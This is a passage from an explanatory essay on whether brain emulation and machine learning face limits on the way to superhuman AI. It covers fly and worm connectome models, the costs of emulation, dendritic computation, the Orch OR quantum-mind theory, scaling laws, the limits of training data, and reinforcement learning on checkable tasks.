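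Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has a working model of even this worm's tiny nervous system. Schons answers that small animals can be harder to measure than large ones. The best recordings from a single worm capture about half of its neurons when it is held still. When it can crawl, they capture less than a third, because no software can follow its twisting body.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

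An adult fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. The first complete map of one, FlyWire, took 33 person-years of manual correction, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026). *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used this map to model 127,400 neurons at roughly level 4 of the roadmap.

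Every neuron in the model follows the same rules. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts and leaks back towards that value after a disturbance. With time in milliseconds and g standing for recent input from other neurons, the equations are

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. g rises if the first neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52. Under these equations, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time. The team could freely adjust only the 0.275 figure. The other numbers came from earlier experiments and models. A machine learning program had predicted from the microscope images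 which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, so the result depended on how a fly's brain is wired.

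The team then tested the model's predictions on live flies. They bred flies in which light would activate a single type of neuron, and did this for 106 types in the brain's feeding area. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

More surprisingly, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to a liking for mild salt, would suppress feeding but could not block the response to strong sugar. As predicted, live flies with these neurons activated were less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but still drank one 20 times as concentrated. Nobody had known that the neurons had this effect, so the modellers could not have tuned the model to produce it.

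Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were consistent with experiment. This figure is a little generous, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a type of neuron affects the proboscis, and most types don't. A model that always predicted "no effect" would have got 87 per cent of those 106 right. Accuracy on the other predictions was 84 per cent. Press accounts such as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* give 95 per cent, which matches the score on the 106 types alone (101 correct), not the paper's overall figure.

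The model missed the effects of some inhibitory neurons because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless another input is present. It also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea matters for feeding. Disabling a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides impaired feeding much as silencing the neuron did. Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, the same kind of chemical signal that the worm's wiring did not show.

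The fly and worm models were tested differently, so the fly's 91 per cent and the worm's poor fit do not mean that flies are easier to emulate. Most of the fly predictions were about whether a neuron takes part in feeding or grooming, two well-understood reflexes. The worm model had to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, which is much harder. Nobody has shown that the fly model would pass that test.

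### Eon Systems and the embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes a cloud of dots beside the fly, shaped like a fly's brain and captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the virtual fly the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

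Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of brain and body models that other researchers had already published.

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain wiring | The FlyWire map, through Shiu's model |
| Vision | A separate model based on fly wiring, with little influence on behaviour |
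| Body | An X-ray scan of a real fly, with 87 joints |
| Sensory input | Engineers' choice of which neurons to activate, and how strongly |
| Commands to the body | A few output neurons, whose effects engineers set by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between brain and body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and if the activity spreads to certain output neurons, the body starts its grooming routine. Other output neurons control turning, forward speed and feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. In Eon's fly, the brain model determines when the animal turns or grooms, but separate controllers control how the legs move.

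The model cannot learn because the strengths of its connections are fixed. Real animals learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, and the model has no rule for doing this. A connectome alone cannot supply the rule because it shows the synapses at one moment and not how experience changes them. The model also lacks most internal states, such as hunger, which affects how a real fly responds to sugar. Even an accurate copy of a brain's wiring would be of little use as a route to superhuman AI if it could not learn.

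Lifelike movement is not good evidence of a faithful copy either. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter reported that the project was a response to Eon's announcement. Random links carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate neural network then learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because only the added network learned.

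Eon's fly has a better claim to be a copy than this, because Shiu's experiments had shown that the measured wiring links sugar to feeding and touch to grooming. But its walk tells us nothing about the brain. Eon could find out how much the wiring contributes to the rest of the fly's behavior by repeating Shiu's shuffling test on the whole system. If the fly still found the banana with scrambled connections, the added parts would be guiding it there. When The Decoder reported on the video, Eon had not released the code that links brain to body, so outsiders could not run this test.

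### Flies that play video games

FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord and carries commands to the legs and wings. In 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system that covers both. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Mineault thinks including the nerve cord could greatly improve simulations, because modellers can now send commands to a virtual body through more of the fly's own wiring.

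Within days of the release, programmers were posting videos of a model of the fly's brain playing games. In one, the software engineer Alex Wormuth fed each frame of the shooting game Doom into the model's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to press the controls. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as punishment. Leong concluded that the demonstrations confirmed the map's practical value.

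Mineault looked at the source code of those he could find and was less convinced. Most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind a demonstration with the rhythm game Beat Saber said the system had been overtrained on one music track, did not work on others and made little use of what was on the screen. Other programmers trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome model itself through training. In such cases, Mineault wrote, "the connectome is beside the point". He considers a complete loop through an unaltered connectome an open research problem, partly because the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

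He also says that wiring varies little from one fly to another and largely determines what the fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A method that works for flies might therefore fail for mice or people, even with an equally good map.

### What a mouse or human brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Running twenty electron microscopes for five years would cost $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing by hand would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. These cost estimates may have been too low, because at 40 hours per neuron the corrections alone would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million years of full-time work.

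Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for around $100 million, thanks to three advances. One is a Google program called PATHFINDER, which cuts the manual work by a factor of about 80. Another is expansion microscopy, in which a polymer swells the tissue to 20 times its normal size. Light microscopes cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but in swollen tissue that limit corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain, which is fine enough to trace neurons without an electron microscope. The third comes from the non-profit E11 Bio, which labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

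A connectome is only part of an emulation. Schons's estimates below, which cover both, assume that software will soon do nearly all the corrections.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| First connectome | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About $100 billion |
| Each later connectome | Tens of millions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |
| First convincing emulation | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | Tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |
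| Possible delay beyond that | 10 years | 20 to 50 years |

Schons adds that costs could easily be ten times higher. The human connectome figure is the mouse figure multiplied by 1,000, and it is larger than his estimate for a complete human emulation. The connectome figure is based on today's prices for microscopes and data storage, so the two are compatible only if those prices fall a lot. The dates also depend on someone first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, which he expects to take three to eight years. Eon's goal of emulating a mouse brain by 2028 is much more ambitious than this timeline.

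Running the model is the easier part. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of a real brain's speed. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan that was far too coarse to show individual cells. The model had as many neurons as a human brain but wasn't a copy of one. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from each other, a delay that better hardware could reduce.

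### Gaps that money may not close

Slicing, imaging, tracing, storage and computing are limited mainly by cost. The same procedures work on a small piece of brain and a large one, and most of them are getting cheaper. Recording neural activity is harder. Today's best optical methods can follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion, 860,000 times as many. Light cannot reach deep into living tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

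Even a complete recording might not be enough, because models with different connection strengths can sometimes produce the same activity. Researchers can distinguish between such models by stimulating neurons and observing what changes, as Randi's team did. But at that team's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating every neuron in a mouse brain once would take 66 years, far longer than a mouse's lifespan of about two years. Researchers could stimulate many neurons at once and divide the work among many animals, but they would then have a model of a generic mouse brain rather than a copy of a particular mouse's brain. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic too. An emulation of a generic human brain would be enough for superhuman AI if it could learn.

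The alternative is to work out how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules after death. Schons calls this approach speculative and thinks researchers have neglected it. The best test so far uses a zebrafish larva. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it behaved, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. They are still correcting the tracing of neurons in those images. With both kinds of data from one animal, they can check how well structure predicts activity. If preserved tissue contains enough information, the remaining problems are mostly a matter of cost. But if preservation destroys something essential that no instrument could ever measure in a living brain, that loss is a barrier to copying the brain.

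Emulating even a generic brain would be impossible if a model had to track single molecules to reproduce what the brain does, and no computer could ever handle that much detail. It would also be impossible if the rules by which synapses change depended on something nobody could measure or compute. The worm and fly experiments give no sign of either problem. Their models left out neuropeptides and learning, and nobody has yet built a model that includes every synapse, receptor and neuropeptide as measured in a single animal. Until someone does, missing data will be enough to explain the failures.

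## Whether neurons do something computer models leave out

Shiu and colleagues' fly model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Real neurons are far more complicated, and critics of brain emulation draw two different conclusions from this. One is that an emulation needs finer detail, and so more computing power. The other is that neurons do something no algorithm can reproduce, which would be a logical barrier. Plenty of evidence supports the first conclusion, but that evidence doesn't support the second.

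### Dendrites that compute

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body. In a point model, dendrites only add these inputs together. If real dendrites did only this, a single neuron could never compute exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. Suppose the inputs have strengths a and b, and the neuron fires when their total exceeds a threshold T. Because the neuron is silent without input, T is at least zero. For the neuron to respond to each input alone, a and b must each exceed T. But then a + b also exceeds T, so the neuron fires when it receives both.

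For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from dendrites in brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Some dendrites produced electrical pulses that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but hardly at all to both together, a rule called exclusive-or. The team demonstrated the exclusive-or response in a computer model of the cell, not in living tissue. Three connected point neurons can follow the same rule, so modelling a neuron with such dendrites takes more computation but is no harder in principle.

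Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a large cell in layer 5 of the rat cortex, which solves thousands of equations for the voltages and currents in the cell's branches. They sent random signals to the simulated cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. A network with one hidden unit was enough for a simple point neuron, but the layer 5 cell needed seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, this larger network would assign a higher probability of firing to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers.

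Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses that pass more current when the membrane around them is already active. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether nearby synapses are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

In *In the Spotlight*, ELSC, the researchers' own institute, translated the result into 600 to 900 artificial neurons for each real one. But Beniaguev and colleagues had warned that the size of their network was only an upper limit, because a different design might do the same job with less. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presented such a design. The model has a set of internal memories that fade at different rates, and it adds up neighbouring inputs branch by branch before combining them. It predicted the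 same simulated cell about as well with 8,104 adjustable numbers instead of about 10 million, which means much of the apparent complexity had come from using an unsuitable kind of network.

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of equal size predict simulated human cells from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than the corresponding rat cells. How much of this complexity a brain uses is a separate question. One way to study it is to build networks from Spieler's model neurons and vary each neuron's complexity separately from the number of neurons, as *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does.

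### What the extra detail would cost

This rough estimate of the computing power needed assumes that each adjustable number takes two operations per step, a multiplication and an addition, and that the model runs 1,000 steps a second. Spieler's model then needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ operations a second for each neuron, and Beniaguev's network about 2 × 10¹⁰. The table multiplies these figures by 86 billion neurons and compares the results with the data centre Colossus 2's peak of about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. It also includes three estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

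| Level of detail | Operations a second for one human brain | Brains Colossus 2 could run |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million |
| Spiking neurons (roadmap) | 10¹⁸ | 1,400 |
| Spieler's model neuron | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Beniaguev's network | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| Electrical currents inside neurons (roadmap) | 10²² | 0.14 |
| Metabolism inside neurons (roadmap) | 10²⁵ | 0.00014 |

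If Spieler's model captures what matters, dendrites raise the computing power needed to about 1,400 times Carlsmith's best guess, which existing hardware could supply. That estimate is probably too high, because most neurons in a human brain are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs each. But human cortical neurons can have many more synapses than the 1,278 inputs in the simulated cell.

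Carlsmith reports an argument from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, that modeling dendrites should increase the computation only modestly. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes about 1,010 operations, one to add each input and ten to apply the threshold. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own threshold, brings the total to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of branches can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. But Carlsmith's own estimate counts operations only when a signal arrives. He notes that the number of operations could easily rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000 if a model has to update every branch every millisecond.

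The computation in the table's bottom row would be a serious obstacle, because running it on today's chips would take about half the world's present energy supply. But nobody has shown that an emulation must include metabolism in such detail, and better hardware would reduce the energy needed.

All these studies are limited because the network imitates a simulation rather than a living cell. Carlsmith points out that nobody really knows how accurate the detailed simulations are, because researchers can't yet deliver a chosen pattern of signals to thousands of synapses in a living brain and record the response. A real neuron might therefore do more than the simulation. But the simulation runs on an ordinary computer, so the difficulty of imitating it can't be evidence that neurons do something uncomputable.

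### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose thought that his argument from Gödel's theorem required an uncomputable process somewhere in the brain. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, in a theory they call orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Microtubules are hollow tubes, 24 nanometres across, that help cells keep their shape. They are made of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between shapes. According to the theory, tubulin molecules can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two or more shapes, and large groups of them compute together much like the parts of a quantum computer.

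In ordinary quantum theory, a measurement on a superposition yields one of its possible states at random. Penrose proposed that gravity also ends superpositions without any measurement. Matter in two arrangements at once would curve space in two ways at once, and he thought that such a state must be unstable. It should last for a time of roughly

τ = ħ/E,

where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. More matter means a larger E and an earlier collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give a time of half a second for a billion tubulins, the number in about 1,000 neurons if a tenth of their tubulin takes part. At the same rate, a single tubulin would stay in superposition for about 16 years.

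These claims alone do not make the brain uncomputable. If the outcome of each collapse were random, a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate it. Penrose therefore adds that the outcome is neither random nor the result of any algorithm. The case against AI depends entirely on this addition, which is the least developed part of the theory because Penrose has no equation that determines which outcome occurs.

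### How long the states could last

A superposition is easy to disturb. When a passing molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, the molecule carries away information about where the object is, and the quantum effects of the superposition disappear. Physicists call this decoherence. Builders of quantum computers often have to cool their machines to near absolute zero to slow decoherence, whereas brains are warm and wet.

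Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast a neuron would lose a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition all those ions would be on both sides of a membrane about 10 nanometres thick. One collision with a water molecule locates an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, which is easily precise enough to show which side it is on. A single ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the time falls to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because locating any one of them is enough to show whether the neuron fired.

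Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance that moves along a microtubule and is in two places at once, at least one tube's width apart. The nearest charged particle in the surrounding fluid would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan and his co-authors agreed that neurons do not enter superpositions of firing and not firing, but replied that Tegmark's microtubule calculation was about the wrong theory, because it modelled a moving disturbance that Orch OR does not include. Orch OR needs atomic nuclei to be displaced by only about their own width, some ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. A smaller separation affects the surroundings less, so the superposition lasts longer. They also allowed for water weakening electrical forces, and treated tubulin as a pair of opposite charges whose effects largely cancel at a distance. These changes increased the estate of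 how long the superposition lasts to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that a gel of the protein actin periodically surrounds the microtubules and keeps disturbances away, which would extend the time further.

| State or process | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
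| The same, protected by actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Speech, thought and movement (Tegmark) | 10⁻² to 1 |

Hagan and colleagues fairly object that Tegmark tested a different model, but their own figures are very optimistic. They appear to use the electrical properties of a single tubulin, whereas the theory needs billions in a shared state. That state should decay much sooner, as the million ions did in Tegmark's calculation. Even if the shared state lasted 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, gravity would end it in that time only if 5 to 50 billion tubulins took part. By the same conversion, that is 5,000 to 50,000 neurons, so the state would have to spread from cell to cell without disturbance.

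Hagan and colleagues answer that cells might actively protect the state. A laser stays in an orderly quantum state at room temperature because it receives energy faster than its surroundings can disrupt it, and they propose that metabolism does something similar for microtubules. They also object that Tegmark's formula implies the state would last less time at lower temperatures, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. *Quantum Models of Mind*, which is also critical of Orch OR, replies that this objection rests on a mistake about the temperature range involved.

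Tegmark's calculation doesn't affect every quantum theory of the mind. In a reply, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Henry Stapp explains that his own theory relies on decoherence. He also says that the theory uses different effects from those a quantum computer uses.

### Anaesthetised mice, rats and a detector under a mountain

Experimenters have since tested parts of the theory. Several tests involve anaesthetics, because Hameroff thinks these drugs remove consciousness by disturbing quantum forces inside proteins such as tubulin.

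In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Na Li and colleagues compared four forms of the anaesthetic gas xenon. Their chemistry is almost identical, but the nuclei of xenon-129 and xenon-131 have spin, a quantum property that makes them slightly magnetic. Mice needed roughly 40 to 50 per cent more of these two than of xenon-132 and xenon-134, which have no spin, before they lost the ability to roll back onto their feet. Weight is unlikely to explain the difference. The forms without spin are heavier, but they were about as potent as each other, even though they differ more in weight than xenon-131 and xenon-132 do.

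If other laboratories confirm the result, it will be good evidence that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia. But nuclear spin can also change the speed of some ordinary chemical reactions, and the experiment did not show where in the cell the effect occurs. Even a confirmed result would therefore leave open whether microtubules are involved, and it would have no bearing on gravity or computability.

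A group led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College tested the role of microtubules more directly in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). Rats given epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane. This suggests the anaesthetic acts partly through microtubules. But microtubules could matter for an entirely classical reason, since neurons also use them as tracks for moving materials around the cell.

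Physicists have also tested for the collapse itself. A random, gravity-related collapse should jolt charged particles slightly and make them give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. They found none, which ruled out the simplest version of the model that Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi had each proposed (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). The result doesn't rule out Penrose's own idea, because he doesn't specify how the collapse happens and denies that it must produce radiation. Finding the radiation would have been a major discovery about gravity, but it wouldn't have shown anything about brains. The collapse in Diósi's version is also random, so a computer could simulate it.

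More recent work has mostly added indirect support for quantum effects in cells. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. This effect is very different from a superposition of protein shapes lasting long enough to influence a thought. In a 2025 article in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, Wiest combined the anaesthesia results with a disputed brain-scanning study and argued that experiments now support a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. Even if he is right about consciousness, none of these experiments tested whether an animal needs quantum effects to solve a problem.

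No experiment could show directly that a brain process is uncomputable. Any experiment yields a finite list of results, and an algorithm could produce that list by simply storing it. The evidence would have to come from a physical theory that had passed many other tests and whose equations no algorithm could solve. Orch OR would need such equations before anyone could test its claim that the brain does something uncomputable.

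### Why a quantum brain could still be computable

Quantum processes in the brain would not by themselves make it impossible for an ordinary computer to simulate in principle, but they could make an exact simulation intractable. A computer can simulate a quantum system by keeping track of one number for every combination of states its parts could be in. For n parts with two states each, that is 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty parts need about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill some 18 million gigabytes of memory. Three hundred parts would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

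Quantum computers can simulate quantum systems with much less computation because they are quantum systems themselves. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that quantum computers still can't do anything a Turing machine couldn't do with enough time. A finite region of space holds only a limited amount of information, and a measurement reveals only part of what a quantum state contains. If microtubules did perform quantum computation, and Penrose were wrong that the collapse is uncomputable, brain emulation might have to wait a long time for very large quantum computers, but it would still be possible.

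Quantum computation would affect machine learning only if some part of intelligent work depended on it, and Grabowska and Gunia find no reason to think that general intelligence requires it. Human abilities don't suggest it either, since people are terrible at splitting very large numbers into their prime factors, the best-known task at which quantum computers should excel.

### States that nobody can copy

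The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), that a brain depends on quantum states that nobody can copy. He doesn't claim that brains are quantum computers or that they do anything uncomputable.

No machine can copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Under quantum theory, a machine that copies 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 must act on each part of a superposition separately, so it turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. Two copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), or 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, which is a different state. A machine that copies definite states correctly therefore fails on their superpositions. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because the measurement changes it.

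This theorem wouldn't prevent copying memories that consist of the strengths of synapses, because ordinary information can be copied freely. But quantum events affect whether a particular channel in a neuron's membrane opens, and the brain might amplify such an event until it determines whether the neuron fires. If a person's choices depend on details like these, no scan could capture enough to predict them, and a copy would soon act differently from the original. Tegmark's calculation doesn't exclude this, because unmeasurable details could affect choices even if the superpositions don't last. Aaronson presents the idea as speculation and thinks future research on the brain could provide evidence for or against it.

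This would be a serious problem for someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation, because the copy might not be the same person. It matters very little for AI, because engineers could replace the unknown quantum details with random numbers, and the result might be a different but equally intelligent person. Machine learning doesn't involve copying anyone's brain, so the theorem doesn't limit it.

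## What measurements of AI progress show

If machine learning were close to a barrier, new models should be improving on old ones by less and less. Up to December 2026, the broad measures of AI capability show no such slowdown, and some have risen faster since 2024 than before. But most of these measures cover work that a computer can score, and models do noticeably worse at work that takes judgement.

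### Scaling laws and the constant in the formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

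L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The second term is the extra error from using too small a model, and the third is the extra error from training it on too few tokens. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays constant. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so ten times as much computing power is enough to increase both by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The last two terms then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86.

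| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Each row takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. E measures how unpredictable the text is, not how intelligent a model can become. Nobody, however clever, can work out the next word after "the winning raffle ticket belonged to". A model whose loss had fallen to E would predict its text as well as anything could, but we can't tell from the formula what else it could do.

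The average also hides most of what people care about. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Its average loss falls by ln(100)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That is less than a hundredth of the fall from the first tenfold increase in computing, yet the model can now solve hard problems.

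The 2022 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph, found that the original fit was poor, and estimated E at 1.82. Their estimate of this supposed floor differs from the original by more than the gain from ten times the computing power. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, and companies now spend heavily on further training by trial and error and on letting a model reason at length before it answers.

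### The supply of human text

The third term in the formula depends on how much text there is. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up the high-quality text by 2026. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected models to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets grew 2.4-fold every year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years.

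Under the 2022 formula, a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.73, which is 0.04 above the floor. Most of the improvement in average prediction would therefore come before the text ran out. The shortage could still be harmful, because small differences in loss can matter a great deal.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Developers can also have models write new text, but that text may leave out rare cases. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on that sample will never produce it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each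 generation of models is trained on the output of the last, the models lose the rare cases first and eventually write nonsense. Later experiments avoided this collapse by keeping the original human text in the training data.

If a model writes a thousand short programs and a computer runs them and throws away the failures, the remaining programs are better than the model's average work. They also show which attempts succeeded, which is information that was not in the human text. The amount of this kind of data is limited by computing power and by the supply of checkable problems.

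In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, computing power or algorithmic progress would hold the company back in the next 12 months, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

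### Whether imitation sets a limit

Even a model trained purely to imitate people, for example by predicting their writing, can somewhat surpass them. Suppose that in some chess position 60 per cent of players find the best move, and the rest are split among several poor ones. An imitator that chooses moves in the same proportions finds the best move 60 per cent of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. For *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, roughly beginner level. When they made it favour the moves it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1500. This method fails wherever most players make the same mistake, so it can't take a model very far beyond the players it learned from.

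Go programs became much stronger when they stopped imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared a network trained on strong players' games with one trained only by playing against itself. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training. Self-play suits Go because the rules determine who has won.

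Developers now apply the same idea to language models wherever a computer can check the result.

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, runs the code or verifies the proof.
3. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The improved model starts again on the same problems or harder ones.

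The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this procedure alone, without worked examples written by people, raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with rewards to the original models. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when both were given hundreds of attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. On this view, rewards make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and the limit inherited from human text remains.

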